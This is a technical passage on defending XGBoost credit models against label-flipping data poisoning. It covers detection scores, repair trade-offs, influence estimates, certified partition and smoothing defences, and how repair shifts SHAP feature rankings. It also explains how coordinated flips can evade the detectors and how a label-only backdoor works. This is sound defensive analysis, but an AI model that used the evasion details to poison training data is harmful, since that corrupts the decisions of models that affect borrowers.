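Luo and colleagues, Wilton and Ye, and Su and colleagues all measured predictive performance but not feature importance. For a fully trained model, part of the effect on importance follows from the formula for the best score. Generalised cross-entropy at q = 0.7 multiplies every score, and therefore every SHAP value, by 3.3, so each feature's share stays the same as under log-loss. Switching to this loss would not undo the rise in A's share under symmetric noise, and B would still rank above A after the targeted flips.

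A robust loss might still limit how much importance irrelevant features gain when late trees isolate flipped labels, since it blocks many of those splits. Testing this would require training both versions of XGBoost on the same flipped labels, with the random columns described earlier, and comparing how much importance those columns receive. Raw SHAP totals and total gain would not be comparable between the two versions, because changing the loss changes the scale of both measures even on clean labels.

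## Finding and repairing flipped labels

Unlike a robust loss, label sanitisation tries to find the wrong labels, then corrects or removes them or gives them less weight. Most methods score how suspicious each label looks and flag those past a threshold. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes the threshold as a trade-off between catching more wrong labels and flagging fewer correct ones.

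### From scores to a repaired table

Suppose the bank doubts some of its 16,000 training labels. It could take these steps:

1. Score every loan, preferably by cross-validation, so that no loan's score comes from a model that trained on it.
2. Choose a threshold and flag the loans past it.
3. Check the true outcomes of a random sample of flagged loans and a random sample of unflagged ones.
4. Correct every label that the checks show to be wrong. Remove, relabel or down-weight the other flagged loans.
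5. Retrain, and compare the result with the unrepaired model on clean validation labels. Keep the clean holdout for the final test.

The bank can use the samples from step 3 to choose a repair. Suppose it flags 1,600 loans, checks 100 of them and finds 60 wrong labels. It also checks 200 unflagged loans and finds four wrong labels. Its best estimate is then 960 wrong labels among the flagged loans and 288 among the unflagged ones.

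| Treatment of all flagged loans | Loans left | Wrong labels left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,000 | 1,248 | 7.8% |
| Remove | 14,400 | 288 | 2.0% |
| Relabel | 16,000 | 928 | 5.8% |

Relabelling corrects 960 labels but corrupts 640. With two classes, it reduces errors only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. Removing the flagged loans leaves a cleaner table but discards 640 correct labels, many of them probably from unusual borrowers. The estimate of missed errors is rough, because four errors in 200 checks are consistent with about 80 to 730 wrong labels among the unflagged loans.

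Down-weighting keeps the flagged loans but multiplies their gradients and Hessians by a number below 1. This also makes small groups harder to learn, because `min_child_weight` sets a minimum for the sum of the weighted Hessians in a leaf. The 30 loans with guarantors in the earlier example have a total Hessian of 1.4, enough to form a leaf at the default minimum of 1. At half weight their total is 0.7, so XGBoost would reject the leaf.

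### How the scores work

Consider three loans with the recorded label "repaid". The first borrower really defaulted, so the label is wrong. The second looked likely to default but repaid because of a guarantor. The third is an ordinary good customer. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label:

| Loan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
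| Flipped | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Guarantor | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Five common scores use this history or the loan's neighbours:

- Neighbour disagreement is the share of the k most similar examples that have a different recorded label.
- AUM, short for "area under the margin", is the average over rounds of the recorded label's score minus the highest score of any other class. With two classes, the margin in each round is ln[q/(1 − q)]. A negative average is suspicious.
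- The likelihood ratio, LRT, is q divided by the probability of the class that the model predicts. It is 1 if the model predicts the recorded label and lower if it doesn't.
- Confidence times correctness is the average of q multiplied by the share of rounds in which the model predicts the recorded label. Low values are suspicious.
- The gradient score is the largest absolute gradient in any round, which for log-loss is the largest value of 1 − q.

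With invented neighbour counts for k = 10, the three loans score as follows:

| Score | Flipped | Guarantor | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| AUM | −1.31 | −0.34 | 1.31 |
| LRT after round 5 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| Confidence × correctness | 0 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Largest gradient | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

All five scores rank the flipped loan as the most suspicious, but four of them also make the guarantor loan look suspicious. LRT is the exception only because the model has learned about guarantors by round 5. After round 3, the guarantor loan's LRT was 0.43. With more training, however, the model may also learn the flipped label. Eisenbürger and colleagues found that the LRT values of flipped and correct examples converged during training, while the other three model-based scores separated them about equally well throughout.

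Su and colleagues criticise relying on gradient size alone to judge which examples matter. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) adds that a wrong label's gradient shrinks as the model fits it. Its method instead uses the gradient's pattern, which fitting does not change. It isn't clear how to apply this to a two-class XGBoost model, where each example has only one gradient value per round.

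The nearest-neighbour rule in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* replaces an example's label with the most common label among its neighbours if the share of neighbours with that common label reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.75 would correct the flipped loan and leave the guarantor loan's label unchanged. A threshold of 0.5, the value in the paper's main tests, would change both labels.

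Those tests used linear classifiers, each trained on 100 examples from one of three datasets. A greedy attack on 20% of the labels multiplied the error by between 2.8 and 6.0. Relabelling brought the error back to about its original level on two datasets and slightly above it on the third. It also raised the error slightly when nobody had attacked the data. The paper expects an aggressive attacker to flip examples far from the boundary between the classes, where a wrong label stands out from its neighbours. It leaves subtler and coordinated flips to future work. (The next section covers a test of this rule against Timber.)

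On a bank's table, the rule also depends on how the analyst measures similarity. Without rescaling, a difference of 1,000 in income would outweigh any difference in years of employment. Irrelevant features would also add noise to every distance.

Ponti, Oliveira and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Data Quality with Training Dynamics of Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, introduced the product of confidence and correctness as a score for training examples in boosted trees. They either remove examples that score below a threshold or train the model repeatedly, subtracting (1 − score) from each example's weight after every pass. As printed, the algorithm starts with weights of 1/n, so the first subtraction would reduce almost every weight to zero, but starting at 1 would avoid this. They report that their methods did better overall than several alternatives, and they used the approach for a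 model that detects forbidden items on an online marketplace.

No score for detecting flipped labels works best on every dataset. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (Ali, Kang and Seneviratne, 2026) compared eight detectors on eight datasets with 5% to 50% of the labels flipped. Scores based on a classifier's confidence, including one from gradient boosting, generally did well, but their ranking varied. Methods that look only for unusual features did poorly, as expected, because flipping a label leaves the features unchanged. A weighted combination of all eight detectors performed about as well overall as Confident Learning, a standard method based on cross-validated probabilities.

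Ali and colleagues flipped the labels to which a logistic regression assigned the lowest probability. With two classes, the flipped labels have a higher probability under the same model, so the first flips should be especially hard to find. This may be one reason why detection generally improved as the flip rate rose.

### Influence estimates for boosted trees

An influence estimate asks how much a training label helps or harms predictions for other examples. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, propose a fast method called BoostIn. For training example i and checked example e, the estimate is

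influence = Σ r g_e (g_i + h_i w)/(H + λ),

where the sum covers every tree in which both examples fall into the same leaf. Here r is the learning rate, H is the leaf's total Hessian and w is the leaf value before the learning rate applies. A positive result means that example i lowers the loss on example e, and a negative one means that it raises it.

The earlier leaf contains 22 defaults, all with a predicted default probability of 0.95, and the bank recorded one of them as a repayment. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.3, the flipped label's influence on a checked default in the same leaf is about −0.007. Each correct label has an influence of about +0.00035, so about 20 of them offset the flipped one.

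Adding up these influences over a set of checked loans gives each training label a total, and the labels with the most negative totals are the most suspicious. The checked labels need to be right, because if they contain the same systematic errors as the training data, the flipped training labels will appear to help.

An alternative is to remove one example, retrain the model and measure the change, but this is slow. On Spambase, finding every training example's influence on one prediction took 51 minutes this way and about half a second with BoostIn. Removing examples one at a time also works badly for finding influential groups of examples, because each removal can change the structure of the trees. In one test, removing the two examples with the largest individual effects changed the loss less, on average, than removing only the one with the largest effect. BoostIn assumes that the splits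 stay fixed, which is less realistic, but it selected more influential groups.

Brophy and colleagues tested how well influence methods can identify wrong labels, using 22 datasets and four boosting libraries, including XGBoost. They flipped 40% of the training labels at random and inspected the 5% to 30% that looked most suspicious. BoostIn and a similar method ranked slightly above simply sorting by training loss, but all three found roughly the same number of flips, even though the influence methods had the advantage of unflipped validation labels. Training loss is therefore a sensible place to start when the errors are scattered.

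### Repair trials with XGBoost

Eisenbürger and colleagues combined four of the scores with removal and relabelling. They trained XGBoost for 15 rounds so it could learn the main patterns, then scored the labels and repaired the flagged ones as training continued. With AUM they flagged labels that scored below 0, and with LRT those that scored below 1. For the other two scores, they fitted two overlapping bell curves to the values and treated the labels assigned to one of the curves as wrong.

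The table shows how often each score correctly classified a label as flipped or intact under pair noise. The last column is the accuracy of a detector that flags nothing.

| Dataset and flip rate | AUM and LRT | Confidence × correctness | Gradient | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 10% | 99.7% | 93.3% | 94.0% | 90% |
| Adult, 30% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 70% |
| Covertype, 10% | 80.9% | 83.1% | 77.2% | 90% |
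| Covertype, 30% | 79.6% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 70% |
| Breast Cancer, 10% | 90.3% | 92.1% | 90.6% | 90% |
| Breast Cancer, 30% | 72.1% | 85.3% | 82.6% | 70% |

On Covertype with 10% noise, all four scores did worse than flagging nothing, meaning they flagged more correct labels than wrong ones. On Breast Cancer, AUM and LRT did little better than flagging nothing at either flip rate.

The Adult results for AUM and LRT are hard to explain. With two classes, these rules flag a label when the model predicts the other class, apart from small differences caused by averaging over rounds, so they are right whenever the model predicts the true class. Detection accuracy should therefore be close to the model's accuracy on the true training labels, yet it is reported as at least 98.5%, although the model was only about 86% accurate on test data. Eisenbürger and colleagues quote best detection accuracies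 of 83% to 87% for Ponti and colleagues on the same dataset, which seem more plausible for such a model.

Finding the flips did much less for the predictions. These are the test accuracies with 30% pair noise:

| Dataset | No repair | Best repair | Worst repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.9% | 86.1% | 85.5% |
| Breast Cancer | 90.4% | 93.0% | 90.4% |
| Covertype | 76.9% | 74.6% | 72.6% |

Relabelling was the best repair on Adult and Covertype, but removal was best on Breast Cancer. The published Breast Cancer accuracies match a test set of 114 patients. If that was the size, the repaired model classified only three more patients correctly. Eisenbürger and colleagues warn that some of their good results may be due to chance.

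### Why good detection may not improve the model

Repairing labels may improve XGBoost's accuracy only slightly if the flips are scattered. Brophy and colleagues report that XGBoost reaches 87.4% accuracy on Adult with the original labels, so even a perfect repair might have added only about 1.5 percentage points to the 85.9% above.

Repair also removes or changes some correct labels. On Covertype, only about 58% of the labels that AUM flagged on its first pass were wrong. If the 79.6% detection accuracy comes from the same pass, AUM found nearly every flipped label but also flagged about a fifth of the training data by mistake. Removing every flagged row would then have discarded about half of the training data.

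Repair on Covertype lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points and recall by 4 to 10 points, depending on the method. The losses seem to have been largest for rare classes. A model trained on few examples of a rare class often predicts a more common one, which makes the rare labels look wrong.

The method that finds the most flipped labels may not produce the most accurate model. In tests by Brophy and colleagues, BoostIn and its close relative found the most flipped labels and gave the best log-loss after correction, but two methods based on how often examples share leaves tended to raise accuracy more.

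Eisenbürger and colleagues recommend treating fewer examples than the estimated number of wrong labels, which usually gave the lowest test log-loss on Dry Bean. Suppose 450 of the bank's 500 most suspicious labels are wrong, but only 510 of the other 1,100 flagged ones are. Relabelling only the first 500 leaves 848 wrong labels in the table. Relabelling all 1,600 leaves 928, because it corrects 510 more labels but makes 590 correct ones wrong.

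The number of flagged labels is itself an unreliable estimate of the number of wrong ones. On Dry Bean, the share flagged by AUM and LRT was close to the true flip rate under symmetric noise. Bean varieties are fairly easy to tell apart, but loan defaults are not. If a two-class model predicts the true label with accuracy a, these rules flag a share

aη + (1 − a)(1 − η)

of the table. With a at 90%, they flag 26% of labels when 20% are wrong, and 10% when none are. The random checks in step 3 give a better estimate.

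### Chosen flips can look more plausible than correct labels

All of these scores look for labels that disagree with a wider pattern. An attacker who flips enough similar examples can change the pattern itself. The earlier targeted attack flipped 200 of 1,000 labels so that they followed feature B instead of A. A fully trained model then predicts the more common recorded label in each group:

| Group | Recorded positive / negative | Labels flagged | Flipped labels flagged |
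|---|---|---|---|
| A high, B high | 315 / 15 | 15 | 0 of 0 |
| A high, B low | 35 / 135 | 35 | 0 of 100 |
| A low, B high | 135 / 35 | 35 | 0 of 100 |
| A low, B low | 15 / 315 | 15 | 0 of 0 |

The detector flags 100 correct labels and misses all 200 flipped ones. Removing the flagged labels makes every remaining label match B. The nearest-neighbour rule fails too, because 79% of the labels in the "A high, B low" group are now negative.

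Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied a similar problem in image classification, an attack that installs a backdoor by flipping labels alone. In one test, on a ResNet-32 (a small neural network) trained on CIFAR-10 images, flipping 3% of the labels made the backdoor work on 99.7% of images with the trigger pattern.

In one comparison, a neighbour check on one pair of classes had an AUC of 0.546, hardly better than chance, when it used the attacked classifier's internal features. The same check had an AUC of 0.967 when it used features from DINOv2, an image model pretrained without the labels. This is a reason to distrust scores from a model that has already fitted the suspect labels.

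Their main advice is to judge a repair by the retrained model rather than by how well it ranks suspicious labels. For the same pair of classes, Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUC than a method that compares each image with the average of its class (0.959 against 0.951). But when the same number of images were deleted under each method and the model was retrained, the backdoor still worked on 67% of triggered images with Confident Learning and 26% with the other method. The two measures can disagree because AUC covers the whole ranking, while only the top-ranked images are deleted.

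The ranking of defences also changed when the attacker knew which one to evade. The class-average method found only 1.4% of the flips, while the cruder neighbour check found 58.5% of the same flips. Catching more flips also eventually stopped helping. In one comparison, finding 45% of them instead of 28% lowered the backdoor's success by only about two points, which could be chance. Dey and Islam tested deletion but not relabelling or down-weighting, and used only one dataset and one type of classifier, so their figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in XGBoost.

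Tabular data has no obvious equivalent of DINOv2, but the bank can check labels by source. In the earlier threat model, the collection agency supplies 4,800 of the training labels and flips 10% of them. If the bank checked 50 of the agency's loans at random, it would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one wrong label, even if the flips were too plausible for a model to detect. The bank would need to compare the agency's error rate with those of its other sources, because honest suppliers also make mistakes.

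### Repair can change feature importance

Removing unusual examples can change the importance ranking even when nobody has flipped a label. In the clean version of the same table, a fully trained model disagrees with 100 correct labels, all of them cases where A points to the wrong class. This is what happens if the analyst removes them:

| Measure | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
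| Rows | 1,000 | 900 |
| First-round gain of A | 320 | 450 |
| First-round gain of B | 80 | 72 |
| B's share of SHAP importance, fully trained model | 28% | 0% |

After removal, A predicts every remaining label perfectly, so the model gains nothing by splitting on B once it has split on A. B is informative in the original data, where 95% of examples with high A are positive if B is also high, compared with 79% if B is low. Accuracy on a clean holdout stays at 90%, so it doesn't reveal the problem. A calibration check would, because the repaired model becomes almost certain of predictions that are wrong 10% of the time.

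Repairing labels after an attack can make a misleading feature ranking worse. In the targeted example, removing the 100 flagged labels also removes the last evidence for feature A, so its importance falls to zero.

These figures are calculations. Eisenbürger et al. and Brophy et al. measured detection and predictive performance, but did not compare feature importance before and after repair. Ali et al. computed SHAP values, but only to explain how their method weights its eight detectors. The closest evidence comes from Brophy et al., who found that removing a single influential example can change the trees' structure, which suggests that importance scores based on splits could change too. Other researchers may have measured repair's effect on feature importance directly.

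An analyst who needs a reliable feature-importance ranking can train three groups of models with the same settings: one on the original table, one on the repaired table, and one on the original table after removing the same number of rows at random. The random removals show how much of the shift in ranking comes from having less data. If the repaired models still rank features differently from the random-removal models, the analyst should check a sample of the labels removed in the repair before trusting the new ranking. If most of those labels are correct, the repair has probably distorted the ranking.

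## Training on separate subsets and certifying the vote

Robust losses and label repair compare each label with patterns in the rest of the data, which an attacker can change by flipping enough labels. Partition aggregation instead limits how much of the model any one label can affect. The analyst divides the training table into separate subsets, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Each label belongs to one subset, so flipping it can change only one vote. The analyst can then certify a prediction by proving that it can't change unless someone flips more than a stated number of labels.

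### Dividing the table

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed the method for image classifiers. For the bank's 16,000 training loans, it could work like this:

1. Apply a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a record into a number, to each loan's features but not its label.
2. Divide that number by 41 and use the remainder to assign the loan to one of 41 subsets.
3. Train one XGBoost model on each subset, with settings and random seeds fixed in advance.
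4. Give each new applicant the class that most of the 41 models predict.

The hash excludes the label because a flip could otherwise move a loan to another subset and change two models. The hash function doesn't need to be secret, because an attacker who can change only labels can't move any loans.

To defend against label flips, Levine and Feizi sort the examples by their features and assign them to subsets in turn, which makes the subsets more equal in size. Their proof for this version assumes that no two examples have identical features. Tables often contain such duplicates, and hashing the features is safer because it always puts duplicates in the same subset.

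The guarantee fails if a label can affect more than one model. If the bank tunes its settings on labels from the whole table, one flip could in principle change all 41 models. Early stopping on a shared validation set carries the same risk, unless the attacker can't alter the validation labels. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the rows and fix a different seed for each model. Using different seeds made the vote more accurate.

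### Counting the flips

Suppose 30 models predict repayment and 11 predict default. In the worst case, each flip changes one vote for repayment into a vote for default. Nine flips leave the vote at 21 to 20, and a tenth could reverse it. The certificate is therefore nine flips. With two classes and an odd number of models, the general formula is

r = (winning votes − losing votes)/2, rounded down.

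With an even number of models or more than two classes, the formula also has to allow for ties.

The certificate is useful even if the table is already corrupted. If at most nine of the bank's labels are wrong, running the same procedure on fully correct labels would have given the same prediction.

Even a unanimous vote of 41 models certifies a prediction against only 20 flips, or 0.125% of the bank's labels. The collection agency in the earlier threat model could flip 480. Certifying a prediction against that many would take at least 961 models, each trained on about 17 loans. If 5% of borrowers default, most of these subsets would contain one default or none. At XGBoost's default minimum child weight, most of the models couldn't make any splits. They would predict repayment for everyone, so the certified vote would have no practical use.

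If the bank distrusts one supplier, it could divide the table by source first. The agency's 4,800 loans would fill 13 subsets and the other loans 28. Whenever at least 21 of those 28 models agree, the agency can't change the prediction, however many of its own labels it flips, because 21 is a majority of all 41 models. However, the 28 models may predict badly for the agency's borrowers if the other sources contain few people like them.

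### What smaller training sets cost

Each of the 41 models trains on about 390 loans, including about 20 defaults. Splitting the data this way makes rare patterns especially hard to learn. The 30 loans with guarantors from the earlier examples would be scattered over the subsets, most of which would contain one or none, so the models couldn't learn the guarantor rule.

Levine and Feizi measured the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. In the first three rows of the table, each network learned only from its own subset. In the last three, the models shared image features learned from all the images without their labels.

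| Training | Subsets | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Attack certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own subset only | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 images added or removed |
| Own subset only | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 images added or removed |
| Own subset only | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Shared features | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 flips |
| Shared features | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 flips |
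| Shared features | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 flips |

With shared features, more subsets gave larger certificates with little loss of accuracy. Without shared features, the models became so weak that more subsets made the certificates smaller. XGBoost doesn't learn from unlabelled data, so the first three rows of the table are probably the closer comparison, although tabular data may need fewer examples than images. The bank can measure how much accuracy it would lose by comparing the vote with a single model on clean validation labels.

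### Why overlapping subsets weaken the count

Giving each model more data means putting some rows in several subsets, so one flipped label can change several votes. If every loan were in three of the 41 subsets, the vote of 30 to 11 would withstand three flips instead of nine. In a standard random forest, each row is in about 63% of the trees' samples, so a single flip could in principle reverse this vote.

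A vote can still be certified when the training subsets overlap. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) derives a certificate for models trained on random subsamples (bagging) and proves that no larger one is possible without assumptions about how the individual models learn. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes the bagging guarantees as probabilistic, whereas separate subsets give a deterministic one. Models trained on more data may also agree more often, which would partly offset the loss from overlap.

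### Checking how many flips each model withstands

Counting votes alone means assuming that one flip is always enough to change a model's prediction, which is often too pessimistic. If each of the 30 models that predict repayment needed at least three flips in its own subset, changing ten votes would take at least 30 flips, and the certified number of flips would rise from nine to 29.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. They calculate how many flips would change each model's vote, then find the fewest flips that would reverse the overall vote. In one CIFAR-10 test, the median certificate was 219 flips with ten subsets and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the certificate was 356 flips with 12 subsets and 82 with 1,200. In several tests, a single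 model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than the vote.

The benefit depends heavily on the model. The median of 219 that Mohgaonkar and colleagues report is still well below the 392 that Levine and Feizi certified with different classifiers, even though it covers only correctly classified images. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' exact calculations apply to neural networks of unlimited width, which behave like a simpler type of model. They also tested ordinary networks and linear classifiers with looser bounds, but not trees.

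For small boosted models, the bank could get part of this information by brute force. It could flip each of the 16,000 labels in turn, retrain the one affected model, and record the new predictions. At a tenth of a second per model, this would take less than half an hour. If no single flip changes the prediction of any of the 30 models that predict repayment, it would take at least two flips to change each one, and the certificate for that applicant rises from nine flips to 19. Testing every pair of flips would mean retraining more than three million models.

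### Smoothing over random labels

Randomised smoothing trains each model on all the rows but adds random label flips. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, consider what would happen if an analyst flipped each training label with probability q, trained a model, and repeated this many times. The final prediction would be the one the models made most often. A few flips by an attacker make little difference to such noisy labels, so they can't overturn a large majority.

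For two classes, if a share v of the models predict the winning class, the prediction withstands

r = ln[4v(1 − v)] / [2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))]

flips, rounded down. The table applies this formula:

| Share of models that agree | Flips certified, q = 10% | Flips certified, q = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 6 |
| 99% | 0 | 19 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 34 |

Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a slower calculation that certifies about twice as many flips. With either calculation, adding more noise certifies more flips for the same majority but makes a large majority harder to reach.

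The method avoids training thousands of models by using linear classifiers fitted by least squares. The score for a new example is then a weighted sum of the training labels, so a formula can bound v. This shortcut fails for boosted trees, because the labels also determine the splits. With XGBoost, the bank would have to estimate v by training many models. To be 99% confident that v is at least 99%, it would need 459 models that all agreed. At q = 40%, the simple formula would then certify 19 flips, about as many as a unanimous vote of 41 subset models.

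On Dogfish, which has 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, Rosenfeld and colleagues could change more than 99% of an undefended model's test predictions by flipping at most 23 training labels per prediction. Their smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of the test images. On CIFAR-10, it certified half of the test images against 175 flips.

### Verifying a single tree

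The aim of formal verification is to prove that a prediction is safe without changing how the model learns. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) presents a verification tool called Antidote. It checks whether removing any n training rows could change a given prediction, on the assumption that an attacker contributed up to n of them.

Antidote checks a prediction without training a tree for every possible set of removals. At each node, it calculates the best and worst score each split could have after the removals and keeps every split that could score best. It follows only the branches that the example being classified would take, then calculates a range for the share of each class in each possible leaf. The prediction is safe if every possible leaf gives the same class. In the paper's small illustration, a leaf has seven white points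 and two black ones. Removing any two points leaves between 71% and 100% white, so the prediction stays white.

For one handwritten digit, Antidote proved in 90 seconds that no set of up to 192 malicious rows could have changed the prediction. Checking this directly would have meant training about 10⁴³² trees. Because its ranges are deliberately wide, Antidote fails to certify some safe predictions. Its counts also aren't certificates against label flips, because it compares the tree with one trained without the malicious rows, not with one trained on corrected labels.

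Drews and colleagues mention XGBoost as a reason to study trees but verify only individual decision trees. Extending the method to boosting would be hard, because uncertainty about one tree makes the gradients for the next uncertain too.

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) calculate, at each training step, a range for each model parameter that covers every value an attacker could cause. The method doesn't cover gradient boosting, which adds trees instead of gradually adjusting a fixed set of parameters. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the ranges can become too wide to be useful after a few steps.

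The next table shows which models researchers have certified. The first three results are for CIFAR-10 and its 50,000 training labels.

| Method | Models | Certified attack |
|---|---|---|
| Separate subsets (Levine and Feizi) | Linear classifiers on learned image features | 392 flips, for half the test images |
| Subsets, with the flips each model needs (Mohgaonkar and colleagues) | Very wide neural networks | 219 flips, for half the correctly classified test images |
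| Randomised smoothing (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | Linear classifiers | 175 flips, for half the test images |
| Formal verification (Drews and colleagues) | Single decision trees | 192 malicious rows, for one handwritten digit |

A brief search up to October 2026 found no computed certificates against label flips for boosted trees, though some may exist, so this section has no flip counts to report for XGBoost. Training on separate subsets is the easiest of these methods to use with XGBoost, because the proof works for any model whose training is repeatable.

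### Two defences against the Timber attack

The closest practical evidence comes from random forests. Calzavara and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels with Timber and its faster variant, TES. They then tried two defences, the nearest-neighbour rule from the previous section and a form of bagging that uses a hash to build 5 to 40 subsets, each with 2.5% to 20% of the rows, and trains a forest on each.

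Averaged over both attacks and four datasets, each defence recovered 0.15 of the F1 score. Compared with clean training, the remaining loss was 0.17 with nearest-neighbour repair and 0.16 with bagging. The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset and attack | Clean labels | No defence | Nearest-neighbour repair | Bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2, Timber | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
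| Musk2, TES | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Breast Cancer, Timber | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Breast Cancer, TES | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Breast Cancer is an easy dataset, on which a tree with a single split reaches an F1 score of 0.95. On Musk2, the attacks may have flipped about two-thirds of the positive labels, as calculated earlier. Neither defence can do much if wrong labels outnumber correct ones among similar examples, because the neighbours and most of the subsets are then wrong too.

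The trial favoured the defender in two ways. Calzavara and colleagues chose each defence's settings by its F1 score on a validation set, to show the defence at its best. They also chose the flips to damage an undefended forest, and an attacker who knew about the defence might have chosen more damaging ones.

The bagging results don't test a certificate. With at most 40 models, even a vote of models trained on separate subsets could be certified against no more than 20 flips, and the attack on Musk2 made about 528. Bagging may still reduce the damage from an attack of that size, but it doesn't guarantee that.

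*On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) also tests an ensemble defence for random forests, meant to need less computing power than very large ensembles. Calzavara and colleagues report that forests with this defence still lost performance at budgets of 10% to 30%.

### Certificates cover predictions, not feature rankings

A certified prediction can still be wrong. If the targeted flips from the earlier examples affected 20% of the bank's table, or 3,200 labels, every subset would contain the same false pattern. The 41 models could then all agree on a wrong answer, which would receive the largest possible certificate of 20 flips.

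None of these certificates covers feature importance either. A prediction can stay the same while the feature that contributes most to it changes from income to debt. Averaging SHAP values over the subset models, much as the methods against first-mover bias average over retrained models, would limit an attacker's influence on the ranking. The limits below are inferred from the vote count rather than from experiments.

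The bank would first convert each model's mean absolute SHAP values to shares, because the raw values have no fixed maximum. In the worst case, one flip moves a feature's share in one model from 0% to 100%. This changes the feature's average share over 41 models by 2.4 percentage points and the gap between two features by up to 4.9 points. A ten-point lead would therefore survive any two flips but perhaps not three.

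A vote on the order of two features gives a stronger guarantee. If 30 of the 41 models rank income above debt, nine flips can't change the majority, as with predictions. Two features that are near-copies of each other would tend to split the vote, and a result of 22 to 19 would withstand only one flip. With three or more features, the votes can also conflict. One majority might rank income above debt, another debt above age, and a third age above income.

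Either way, the ranking describes the 41 small models, which may rely on different features than a single model trained on the whole table would. If the bank makes its decisions with the single model, the guarantee doesn't apply to that model's ranking.
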